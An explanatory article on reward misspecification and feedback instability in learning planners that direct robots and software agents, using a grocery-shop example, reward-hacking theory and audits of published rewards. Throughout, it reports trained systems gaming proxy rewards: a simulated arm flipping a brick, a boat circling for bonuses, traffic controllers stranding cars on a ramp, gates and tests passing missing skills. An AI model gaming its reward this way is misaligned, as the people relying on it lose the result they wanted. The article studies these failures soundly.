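# Goal misspecification and feedback instability in reinforcement learning for planners that control physical agents

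## How a planner directs robots and learns from results

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Robot developers now often build systems with two levels, in which a planner chooses tasks and assigns them to executors, which carry them out. An executor can be the control program of a robot arm or a software agent that fills in an order form.

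A planner that learns from the results of its tasks can go wrong in two ways. In goal misspecification, the reward differs enough from what the designers want that the highest-scoring behaviour isn't the one they intended. In feedback instability, the planner changes in response to results, those changes alter the next results, and the corrections can overshoot until the system oscillates or diverges. Either problem can occur without the other, so a planner with a correct reward can still be unstable.

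### A shop with two robots and an ordering agent

In a small grocery shop, for example, a planner directs two robots that restock the shelves and one software agent that orders goods from suppliers. The planner earns one point whenever the system marks a task as done, and training pushes it to earn as many points per hour as possible. The owner's true objective is to have the right goods on the shelves and nothing broken. The points are a proxy reward, the number that training increases in place of that objective.

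*Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes digital agents, which act on information, from physical agents, which act on the world through a body. The ordering agent is digital because its messages bring a lorry to the back door only indirectly, through other people's systems.

The shop owner tells the planner to keep the pasta sauce shelf full. The planner receives a camera image showing a gap on the shelf and issues a subgoal, an intermediate target for one executor, such as "put six jars of tomato sauce on the second shelf". The robot's own control policy turns that sentence into arm movements. When the arm stops, a judge (a learned model that scores whether a robot completed its task) uses the video to mark the task done or not done. The mark is logged with the images and the subgoal. Overnight, the developers update the planner on the log. In the morning, the shop runs the new version, whose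 choices determine what goes into the next log.

"Done" can mean several things in that account. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), which proposes a common framework for such systems, separates four questions: whether the robot accepted the request, whether execution has ended, whether the intended physical effect holds, and whether that effect satisfies the user. It gives the example of a grasping skill that reports success while the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. In the shop, the robot could finish its movement with the jars on the floor, or place six jars neatly but of the wrong brand. A point for each finished task could depend on any of the four answers, and the earlier ones are easier to measure but further from what the owner cares about.

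### States, actions and returns

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has five ingredients, usually written (S, A, P, r, γ).

S is the set of states. A state s holds everything about the shop that affects what happens next, including the stock on each shelf, the robots' positions and the orders in transit. A is the set of actions, which here are the subgoals the planner can issue. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The reward r(s, a) is the number the planner receives. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Real planners rarely have the full state because they work from incomplete camera images and records.

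The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy π(a | s) is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward ten decisions away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and about 90% as much when γ is 0.99. A planner with a low discount factor will therefore give almost no weight to harm that appears a week later, such as customers staying away because the shelves hold the wrong goods.

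Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Because nobody can observe the whole future, most methods learn to predict the return from a given state or action, and use this prediction, called a value estimate, to improve the policy. What the owner wants enters these definitions only through the reward, r.

### Actions that take minutes

In a standard Markov decision process, each action takes one time step. Restocking a shelf takes many, during which the planner does not control the arm directly. Such tasks are usually modeled with the options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced in 1999. An option is an action that can last many time steps. It has a condition for starting, an internal policy that chooses the smaller actions, and a condition for stopping, at which point control returns to the planner.

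For the planner, what follows a subgoal g is then a probability of the form

P_E(s′, k | s, g)

that is, the chance that the task ends k steps later in state s′, given that executor E carried it out. The expected return from issuing g is the average of R + γᵏV(s′), where R is the discounted reward collected during the task and V(s′) the value of the state in which it ends.

The subscript E matters because the probabilities the planner faces can change with the robot's control policy, even if the shop, the state and the subgoal stay the same. Suppose a robot needs 90 seconds per attempt at the sauce shelf and places the jars properly 80% of the time. In an hour it makes 40 attempts, of which 32 succeed and 8 fail. Its developers then install a faster control policy that needs 60 seconds per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, so in an hour the robot makes 60 attempts, of which 36 succeed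 and 24 fail. Even if the judge never makes a mistake, the planner's reward rises from 32 points an hour to 36 while the number of failed placements triples.

So the planner learns about the combined behaviour of the world and the executor. *Hierarchy in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford's CS 224R, describes the resulting problem. The lower level should practise on the subgoals that the upper level will issue, and the upper level should learn with the lower level it will command, but neither exists at the start. The slides recommend training them separately if necessary, but adapting at least one to the deficiencies of the other.

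### Feedback, and how a correction can make things worse

The shop is a closed loop because its outputs affect its later inputs. Control engineers describe such loops with a few terms. Negative feedback means that the correction opposes the error, so the shop orders more jars when it has too few and sends some back when it has too many. Gain is how strongly the system corrects for an error of a given size. Delay is the time before the correction takes effect. A loop is stable if, after a disturbance, it returns to its operating point or stays near it.

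Negative feedback can be unstable because each correction is based on the last measurement, and the correction needed may have changed since then.

Suppose the shop should hold 100 jars but holds 90, and for simplicity, no customer buys any. Every evening the ordering agent counts the jars and orders exactly the shortfall or returns exactly the surplus. Each correction takes effect in time for the count three days later. The count is 90 on days 1, 2 and 3, so the agent orders ten jars three times, and the stock climbs to 120 by day 6. The agent then returns the surplus several times over, and the stock falls to 60 on day 11 before rising to 170 on day 15. The swings grow even though each order or return is a sensible response to that evening's count. If the agent corrected only a tenth of the gap each evening, the stock would rise gradually to 100 without overshooting. Allowing for the jars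 already in transit would also help. The size of the swings depends on both the delay and the gain, which is the fraction of the gap corrected each evening, so a correction that would be harmless if it took effect at once can destabilize the stock when it takes effect late.

### Three loops, one inside another

The shop contains three such loops. The innermost is motor control, which keeps the arm on its path and the robot upright. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* puts the body's local controller at roughly 50 to 1,000 cycles a second, and the learned movement skills above it at about 5 to 200 in some commercial systems. Even at this level, a robot doesn't have to replan its movements constantly. In *CLIFT* (2026), a study on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the learned policy plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and plans again only after the robot has carried it out, while a separate controller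 keeps the robot balanced.

Task assignment runs around that, on a scale of seconds to minutes. A large general-purpose model may need several seconds to tens of seconds per decision, according to the same framework paper, although the planner in *DynaHarness* (2026) had a median of 913 milliseconds per call over a run of 800 episodes. Both are too slow to catch a falling jar or to stop for a child who steps into the aisle. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore places a fast event monitor outside the planner, with fixed rules that can halt the robot without waiting for the planner to decide.

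The outermost loop is learning, and it takes hours to days. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) gives an example of the lower end, in which Google DeepMind's on-device robot model adapts to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. In the shop, the log has to fill up first, and the new version has to work for a while before the developers can tell whether an update helped. Motor control handles a nudge to the arm, and task assignment handles an empty shelf. If the robot drops every glass jar it touches, only the learning loop can correct that, using evidence that is already a day old.

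The wide gaps between these speeds, which engineers call time-scale separation, are useful. When an upper level changes much more slowly than the level below it, the lower level has time to settle, so the upper level works with a nearly fixed system. The separation weakens as developers retrain the robots more often.

### How current systems divide the work

In most recent systems, both levels are large neural networks. The planner is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. The executor is a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and a short command and produces movements. In Google DeepMind's version, as Parada describes it, Gemini Robotics ER 2 observes the room, works out the steps, delegates each one and tracks progress, while the action model moves the robot's body. The French technology site Clubic adds in *Google dévoile Gemini Robotics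 ER‑2* that developers register the action model as a tool the planner can call, and that the robot keeps moving while the planner works on the next step. The company showed two different robots sharing a task, but its announcement gives no success rates for this. A newer action model followed in November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable.

Some developers replace the trained action model with a general-purpose model that commands the arm. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any task-specific training, had an average success rate of 22.48% on 42 simulated tasks, compared with 19.34% for the best of the trained robot policies listed. GPT-6 Astra still failed on more than three attempts in four.

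The best evidence on the two-level design comes from *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026), which varied one component of such a system at a time. The experiments were mainly in simulation, using a two-armed table-top robot called ALOHA and three groups of five tasks. Short tasks require one movement of one object, long tasks require several movements in sequence, and reasoning tasks describe the target indirectly ("the sourest fruit"). Each task had 200 trials of at most two minutes. The study compared a flat system, in which the action model receives the instruction directly, with a naive hierarchy and with a hierarchy that combined the best component choices.

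| System | Short tasks (simulation) | Long tasks (simulation) | Reasoning tasks (simulation) | Fruits placed correctly (real robot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |
| Naive hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| No planner | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |

A planner therefore helps a great deal with a chain of movements but little with a single one. In simulation, the best hierarchy received the simulator's record of which objects were touching, which no shop can provide. The real robot worked from camera images instead, so its result of 12 out of 15 is more relevant to a shop, though it rests on only five trials.

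The size of the planner's model made little difference, but letting the smallest planner reason before it answered raised success on long tasks from 48.7% to 58.2%. The executor mattered more, and retraining it could sharply reduce success. When Hu and colleagues further trained a small action model on demonstrations from the same simulator in which they tested it, success on long tasks fell from 41.3% to 7.5%. They attribute the drop to the model becoming less responsive to language, so that slight rewordings of a command disrupted its performance. In a check with different models and a different simulated benchmark, training the executor on a single instruction also cut the whole system's success, from 73.3% to 32.0%.

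The team also compared ways of deciding when the planner should take back control. On long tasks, a model that checked whether the robot had finished the subgoal scored 57.4%, a fixed eight-second timer 52.4%, and the planner's own forecast of how long the task would take 43.5%. According to the Stanford lecture, an agent that misjudges completion can get stuck permanently, so the team tested the checker by corrupting its answers. Performance held up with one answer in ten wrong. At higher error rates, false reports of success reduced performance sharply because the planner moved on before the robot had finished. Missed successes did less harm. The corruption was independent from moment to moment, however, and the team notes that a real checker may repeat the same mistake for many frames in a row.

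The results for memory were less clear. Notes from the current attempt did not help much. A summary of ten earlier attempts at the same task raised success on reasoning tasks from 72.6% to 80.3%. On long tasks, success with the summary was 60.0%, but the paper reports both 52.4% and 58.2% for what should be the same baseline, so the gain could be 7.6 percentage points or only 1.8.

Hu and colleagues kept the scenes static and treated response time as unimportant, and neither model learned while performing the tasks. The study is strong evidence about how to divide the work, but it does not address the outermost loop.

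### Has anyone built the whole thing?

The shop planner learns, commands both robots and software, and continues to update while in service. A search of research papers up to November 2026 found no system that does all three. The search did not cover commercial shop and warehouse software, so such a system may well be in use.

Researchers have tested the components of such a planner in different systems. Google DeepMind (2025) described a planner that can look up local recycling rules on the internet and then direct a robot to sort the rubbish, combining digital and physical means in one system. *E³-Orch* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a planner that hands out subtasks to a pool of software agents, without robots. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (2026), a language model is in charge of a mixed robot team, but a fixed calculation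 assigns at most one subtask to each robot, minimising the total time the ground robots need. The calculation runs again at every call, and a switching penalty stops robots from swapping jobs over trivial differences, which is a small safeguard against the frequent switching that feedback can cause. In *RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026), the planner learns from execution by rewriting a playbook, and it reached 45% on the RoboLab simulation benchmark.

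The closest match is ROBO-COP, described in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which the planner and executor change together while the robot works. The planner keeps written notes on what succeeded. Two judges, one that reads the execution record and one that watches video, pick out the parts of each attempt that went well, even if the attempt failed, and the robot's policy trains on them. The system then tests the new policy in service and adopts it only if it passes a set of checks. It also flags old notes that advise against using the learned policy, since they may describe how the robot behaved before an update. A shop would need the same precaution, because a planner with the note "this robot drops glass" would never discover that an update had fixed the problem.

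On ten simulated tasks, ROBO-COP raised success in separate tests from 64.8% with a frozen robot policy to 73.8%. Its checks rejected 5 of 12 candidate policies, and retraining on a fixed schedule without them reached only 65.8%. But on the three tasks that the original policy could already manage alone, ROBO-COP scored 80.0%, below the frozen policy's 89.3%. On a real robot, average success over three tasks rose from 38.3% to 50.0%, entirely because one task went from 7 successes in 20 to 14. On another task, the system had chosen not to train, and when the researchers forced an update without the checks, success dropped from 40% to 20%.

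Even this system lacks much of the full setup. Zhang and colleagues describe no software agent among the executors. The planner's notes change, but its underlying model and the judges stay fixed. The robot's policy learns by imitating its own approved attempts, which is less likely to go wrong than maximising a reward. Reinforcement learning for large two-level robot systems is still "an open (and important!) research direction", according to the Stanford lecture.

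## How a written reward departs from the intended task

The shop's developers have to write the reward as a formula over things the system can measure, and that formula will almost never exactly match what the owner wants. A mismatch matters when it changes which policy scores highest, and many mismatches don't. For example, if the developers gave two points per finished task instead of one, every policy's score would double and the ranking would stay the same.

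### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted these errors into three kinds. In misweighting, the reward includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. For example, the restocking robot's slow policy makes 32 good placements and 8 failed ones an hour, and its fast policy makes 36 and 24. Suppose the owner complains about the broken glass, and the developers subtract 0.1 points for each failure. The fast policy now scores 36 − 2.4 = 33.6 points an hour and the slow one 32 − 0.8 = 31.2, so training still favours the fast one. If a failure really costs the owner as much as a good placement brings in, the true scores are 12 for the fast policy and 24 for the slow one. The fast policy adds 4 good placements and 16 failures, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.25 points for the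 slow policy to score higher.

Pan and colleagues use the term ontological misspecification for a reward built on the wrong concept, one that measures something other than what the designers had in mind. The shop might define "well stocked" as the share of the shelf front that looks full to the camera. One row of jars along the front edge then scores as well as a full shelf, and pulling jars forward is quicker than fetching more. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour, gives a similar hypothetical example in which a home robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter hides things under tables and in the wrong cabinets.

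In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The underside of a stacked brick sits one brick's height above the table, so rewarding the arm for raising the underside seemed reasonable. The arm flipped the brick over instead, which raised the underside and earned the reward without any stacking.

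A reward has the wrong scope when it uses a suitable measure but applies it to only part of the world. If the shop's cameras count breakages in the aisles but not in the stockroom, a planner can raise its score by having the robots hurry in the stockroom. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion into local streets.

They also trained programs on nine deliberately faulty rewards in four simulated settings, including a traffic simulation in which a larger model did more damage than a smaller one. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with a wrong concept, and the only one with the wrong scope. The sample is too small to show which kind is worst, and some cases could fit more than one category. For example, they classify a reward that left out the political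 cost of Covid restrictions as having a wrong concept, but it could equally be described as giving that cost a weight of zero.

### Why almost no simplified reward is safe to maximise

Perhaps the developers could settle for a reward that leaves things out but never misleads. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a reward exists. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

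J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π′ to π raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same score when one is truly better.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (one room) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (two rooms). It is hard to guess in advance that leaving out a second room would make the proxy hackable.

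That robot has only eight policies, since it either cleans or doesn't clean each of three rooms. A learning planner can also adjust the probability of each action, so it has infinitely many. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the full set of such policies, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score, so it can't be a useful simplification of the true reward.

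The proof is easiest to follow for a planner that can pick a policy at random each morning and follow it all day. Suppose one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both, with each reward rescaled so that these two score 100 and 0. Suppose a third policy scores 70 on the proxy and 50 on the true reward. The planner could run the best policy with probability 0.6 and the worst one otherwise, for an expected score of 60 on both scales. The third policy scores higher than this mixture on the proxy, 70 to 60, but lower on the true reward, 50 to 60, so the pair is hackable. An unhackable proxy would have to give every policy the same rescaled score as the true reward does, which would make it the true reward in different units.

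For planners that choose afresh at every step, the argument uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Each reward therefore defines a flat slope over the space of these visit counts. When two slopes point in different directions, there is always some small step that goes up one and down the other.

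The same result holds for the set of all policies whose proxy score is within some small margin of the maximum, and for the set of all nearly deterministic policies. It doesn't hold for a finite set of candidate policies. As long as those candidates behave differently, there is always a proxy that is unhackable, informative and different from the true reward. A team that picks the best of five tested planner versions is therefore in a better position than one that lets training search freely, although someone still has to find such a proxy.

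The definition is very strict, and Skalse and colleagues say it may be too strict. It counts any pair of policies that the written and intended rewards rank in opposite orders, however unlikely training is to reach them. A robot learning to wash dishes won't stumble on a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward gives no credit for one. The theorem means that a designer can't establish safety just by choosing a simpler reward, but it doesn't predict that a given planner will go wrong. It covers only environments with finitely many states and rewards that depend on the current state and action.

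Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition that is easier to use. They start from a base policy, which in the shop might be the way the manager assigns tasks by hand, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking means that a policy trained on the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy. If the base policy is the robot's slow control policy, worth 24 an hour to the owner, and training switches to the fast one, worth 12, that is reward hacking. If the base policy is instead the manager's own assignments, worth only 10 an hour, choosing the fast policy over the slow one would still be a mistake but wouldn't count as hacking. The owner can check for hacking by comparing the trained policy with the base policy, as long as somebody counts the broken jars independently of the reward.

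### Hints that pay better than the task

A robot learns slowly when it is rewarded only for completing a task, because an untrained robot may never complete it. Designers therefore add small bonuses for steps in the right direction, which is called reward shaping. If a bonus is poorly chosen, the robot can earn more reward by collecting it than by completing the task.

Suppose the robot stands five steps from the shelf and earns 10 points when it arrives with the jars, which ends the task. To speed up learning, the developers add a bonus of 1 point for each step towards the shelf, with no penalty for stepping back. A robot that keeps stepping forward and back then earns 1 point every two steps. Without discounting, its total grows without limit. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the total is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, or about 50 points, compared with 14.5 for walking straight to the shelf.

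In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, as DeepMind (2020) describes it, the designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly and added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. With that reward, the best policy was to go in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that says how promising each state is. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

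F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the shop, Φ could be minus the number of steps to the shelf, so it is −5 at the start and 0 at the shelf. If γ is 1, a step forward earns 1 and a step back costs 1, and the loop pays nothing. If γ is 0.99, the first step forward earns 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04 and the step back costs 0.95. That leaves a small surplus, which looks like the old problem again until one adds up the whole sequence:

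(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which is 5. The robot collects 5 points in bonuses whatever it does, so only the 10 points for the real task can make one policy score higher than another.

| What the robot does | Total with a bonus of 1 per forward step | Total with the potential-based bonus |
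|---|---|---|
| Walks to the shelf and finishes | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| Walks to and fro forever | 50.3 | 5.0 |
| Stands still | 0 | 5.0 |

Ng and colleagues proved that this works for any choice of Φ. They also proved that no other form of bonus has the same guarantee if the designer knows nothing more about the environment.

If a task can end in several places, Φ in the formula has to be zero in all of them. Otherwise the last term doesn't cancel, and the robot gains or loses points according to where it stops. If a planner's subgoal lasts k steps, the bonus for it is γᵏΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Omitting the exponent brings back a small incentive to prefer tasks of one length over another.

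The method leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so it also preserves every error in the original reward. If the developers add a potential-based bonus to the reward with the 0.1-point penalty, the fast, jar-breaking policy will still rank higher, and the agent may learn it sooner. The method also does not always speed up learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that its benefit depends on the task's own rewards and on the initial value estimates. They found that adding a constant c to Φ can make the shaping more effective, even though it changes every step's bonus by the same amount, (γ − 1)c, and leaves the ranking unchanged.

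### An audit of published driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) tests whether published rewards for self-driving cars meet basic expectations, such as ranking a crash below staying parked. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications and studied ten of them closely, in most cases writing to the researchers for missing details. They applied eight checks to the rewards. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

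| Check | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward contain unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 publications clearly used shaping. None of the 8 among them that they studied closely discussed any guarantee that it was safe |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | All 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
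| Can a policy learn to exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases. One racing car stuck to the middle of the track because the reward paid for it |
| Is something important missing? | No count given |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count given |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 cases where the researchers described their process |
| Is the published description incomplete? | Yes, in 9 of 10 |

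Knox and colleagues applied the risk check to a system, published in 2018, that learned to drive across an intersection. Its reward was −0.01 for each 0.2-second time step, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. They compared three drives. A successful crossing takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps, and scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway scores −0.1 − 10 = −10.1. A car that never moves reaches the 20-second limit after 100 steps and scores −1.

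Let p be the chance of a successful crossing. Driving and staying put score the same when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. Driving therefore scores better than waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. At the break-even point, there are about five successful crossings for each crash. Counting the half crossing that ends in the crash, and with a crossing about 20 metres long, that is one collision every 110 metres.

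This was one of the two rewards that passed the ranking check. The other, the strictest of the nine, breaks even at about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that this is still 2,000 times the collision rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

One of the seven rewards that failed the ranking check comes from a system built much like the shop planner, in which a learned upper level picks a manoeuvre and a motion planner carries it out. This reward gives about +175 to a drive that crashes halfway and about −3,711 to a parked car, mostly because the parked car loses points at every step for being below the desired speed.

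These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, though Knox and colleagues expect the broad result to hold under other assumptions. One of the seven failures comes from a racing video game, to which real-world safety standards don't apply. The audit analyzes formulas, so it doesn't measure how often any of the trained cars crashed.

A small penalty can help early in training. The penalty in the intersection reward would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to match the drunk teenager's rate of roughly one collision per 2,000 kilometres, and a beginner that crashes on most attempts would then learn that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Training could also start from a policy that already drives reasonably well.

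The same check works on the shop's revised reward, which gives 1 point for a good placement, −0.1 for a failure and 0 for standing idle. One success makes up for ten failures, so working scores higher on average than standing idle whenever more than one attempt in eleven succeeds. An owner who loses as much on a failure as she gains on a success would want the robot to work only if more than one attempt in two succeeds. She can find this mismatch with a minute's calculation, much sooner than by watching the robot break jars.

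Knox and colleagues propose choosing the weights by expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added up. This would suit a shop, which knows the price of a jar, but outcomes without a market price can also be valued this way. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. However, correct prices don't determine what the reward should measure. Suppose it measures the fraction of the journey completed. A robot that always abandons the jars halfway down the aisle then scores the same as one that delivers half the loads and never picks up the rest, although no owner would consider the two equally good.

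The checks also become harder to apply as tasks grow more complex. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, found no other comprehensive method for validating a reward, and called it impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages unwanted behaviour. Knox's comparison of three drives can expose a badly chosen crash penalty, but it can't reveal a loophole nobody has thought of.

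### Errors in the gates and tests around the reward

Besides rewards, developers steer training with gates, which determine when a robot moves on to harder exercises, and tests, which determine whether it is ready. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) argues that all three can indicate success when the skill is missing, and gives examples from the training of one humanoid robot. The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026. The robot exists only in simulation, and all the results come from one training run with one random seed, which took about 14 hours on a laptop. The run trained an executor with no planner above it. The results show that these failures occur, but give little evidence of how common they are.

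One problem was in the reward for following a commanded speed. When the command was to stand still, a robot drifting at v metres per second earned exp(−v²/0.25). This curve is nearly flat around its peak at zero, so a robot drifting at 0.2 metres per second still earns 85% of the maximum. For small v, the loss is about 4v². If drifting has a side benefit proportional to v, perhaps because small forward steps make balancing easier, the benefit exceeds the loss at low speeds. For example, if the benefit is 0.4v, a robot drifting at 0.05 metres per second loses 0.01 and gains 0.02. Bora's robot did creep forward every time it was told to stand still. He then added a penalty of 1.5 times the speed, active only during commands to stand, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. A planner reward that penalises the square of the stock error would also be nearly flat around the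 target.

For training on rough ground, Bora removed the penalty for twisting the waist because it came from the configuration of a different robot that turns at the hips. With no waist term in the reward, the robot turned its waist to the 45-degree limit and kept it there for 100% of the time steps. Every logged statistic was still better than for the corrected policy. The average reward was 27.4 compared with 25.7, and the robot fell in 2.8% of episodes compared with 5.3%. The reward totals aren't quite comparable because only one formula has a waist term, but the difference in falls is harder to dismiss. It suggests that twisting may have helped the robot stay upright, and that keeping it facing forwards led to more falls. Bora eventually solved the problem by giving the waist a commanded angle and rewarding the robot for following it.

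In a leg-lifting exercise, the training program raised the height of the lift whenever the average error, taken over ten joints and the whole motion, was below 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees). This gate never blocked an increase, because the logged average was only 0.06 to 0.07 radians. Yet the hip that was supposed to lift the leg missed its target by 1.03 radians (59 degrees), and the robot kept both feet on the floor. The average stayed low because the hip was one joint in ten and was wrong for only about 30% of the motion, so its error added 1.03 × 0.3 / 10 ≈ 0.03 radians. If the other joints were perfect, the hip could have been wrong by more than 8 radians, over a full turn, and still have passed. A rule against falling didn't help either, since a robot with both feet on the floor rarely falls.

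The program raised the difficulty seven times, always about as soon as its timer allowed. A gate that passes everything gives no information about skill, so Bora recommends logging the number of refusals and treating a gate with none as untested. The checks in ROBO-COP at least meet that standard, since they rejected some of the new robot policies. Bora also replaced the average error with the largest error on the joints that matter, and required the lifted foot to carry almost no weight. One of his thresholds was too strict. It required the foot to be in the air for 50% of the swing, but in the reference motion at half size, the foot was in the air for only about 30%.

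The leg-lifting exercise also had a fault that no reward could have fixed. The target pose put the robot's centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of its supporting foot, so a robot that copied it would fall over. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting positions and the exploration, but none produced a proper one-legged stance. The fix was to correct the pose first and feed it to the motors directly, so that the policy had to learn only the adjustments. A planner can cause the same problem by issuing a subgoal that its robot can't physically carry out. Training will then find whatever feasible behaviour scores highest, which may look nothing like the task.

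His test of balance gave the strangest result. Simulated robots started together, walked for a fixed time and then received a sideways push. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side knocked over 50%. The gentler push looked more dangerous because the robots were walking in step. Each push caught every robot at the same point in its stride, so the test measured how risky that moment was. Adding more robots would only have given a more precise wrong answer. When Bora gave each robot its own random push time, the order became sensible:

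| Speed of push | Walking robots that fell | Standing robots that fell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3% | 10% |
| 1.0 m/s | 27% | 38% |
| 1.5 m/s | 35% | 44% |
| 2.0 m/s | 47% | 62% |

A shop could make this mistake by testing every new planner only at eight in the morning, just after the delivery, when the stockroom is full and the aisles are empty. Even a thousand of these tests would not show how a planner performs at five in the afternoon.

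During training, the program adds random noise to the robot's movements so that it can discover better ones, but this noise can also make a failing robot appear to succeed. In Bora's log, the foot reached 61% to 69% of its target height because the noise was tipping it onto its toe. With the noise off, the foot didn't lift at all. The summary of a test can also be wrong. Bora wanted one of his scripts to report the strongest push that the robots survived in every direction, but it reported the strongest push that no robot fell from in at least one direction. The result looked clean even though 38% of the robots were falling when pushed from another side.

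## Why stronger optimisation makes a small reward error worse

Designers choose a proxy reward because it tracks the true objective on the behaviour they have seen. Training then searches for the behaviour that scores highest. A behaviour can score highly because it is good or because its reward is higher than it should be. A weak search mostly finds ordinary improvements, such as a shorter route to the shelf, while a stronger one also finds rare behaviours whose reward is far too high.

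Suppose nine cars are on a road and a tenth has to merge from an on-ramp. If the nine slow down to let it in, all ten drive at 20 metres per second. If the tenth car stops on the ramp instead, the other nine drive at 30 and the average speed of all ten is (9 × 30 + 0) / 10 = 27. Average speed therefore ranks stranding one car above letting it in.

Travel time gives the opposite ranking. Over 600 metres, ten cars at 20 metres per second take 30 seconds each. If one car is stranded on the ramp, the other nine take 20 seconds each. After ten minutes, though, the stranded car has spent 600 seconds there, so the average is at least 78 seconds and still rising. One stopped car can lower the average speed by only 3 metres per second, but it can add any amount to the average travel time. The two measures agree while all the cars keep moving at similar speeds, and human drivers almost never stop on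 a ramp permanently.

### Larger controllers stopped their cars

Pan and colleagues saw this happen in a traffic simulation. A standard model of human driving controlled most of the cars, and a neural network set the acceleration of the few that had to merge. The network received the position and speed of its own cars and of the cars directly ahead of and behind them. The true reward favoured short journeys and gentle acceleration, and the proxy replaced journey time with average speed. The team trained networks of many sizes. Depending on the setting, the largest had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

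The smaller networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. The larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward. The behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, and they found phase transitions in four of the five cases in which the true reward fell. A developer who tested only networks below the threshold would have had little warning of the change.

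Making a controller more capable in ways other than increasing its size could also lower the true reward. When the traffic controller could choose its acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In a flying game whose reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In a Covid simulation, more testing gave the program better information but slightly lowered the true reward. A workshop that buys a more precise robot arm or a better camera could therefore expose an existing fault in its reward.

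More capability didn't always do harm. In another version of the flying game, the proxy rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, so they did well on both rewards.

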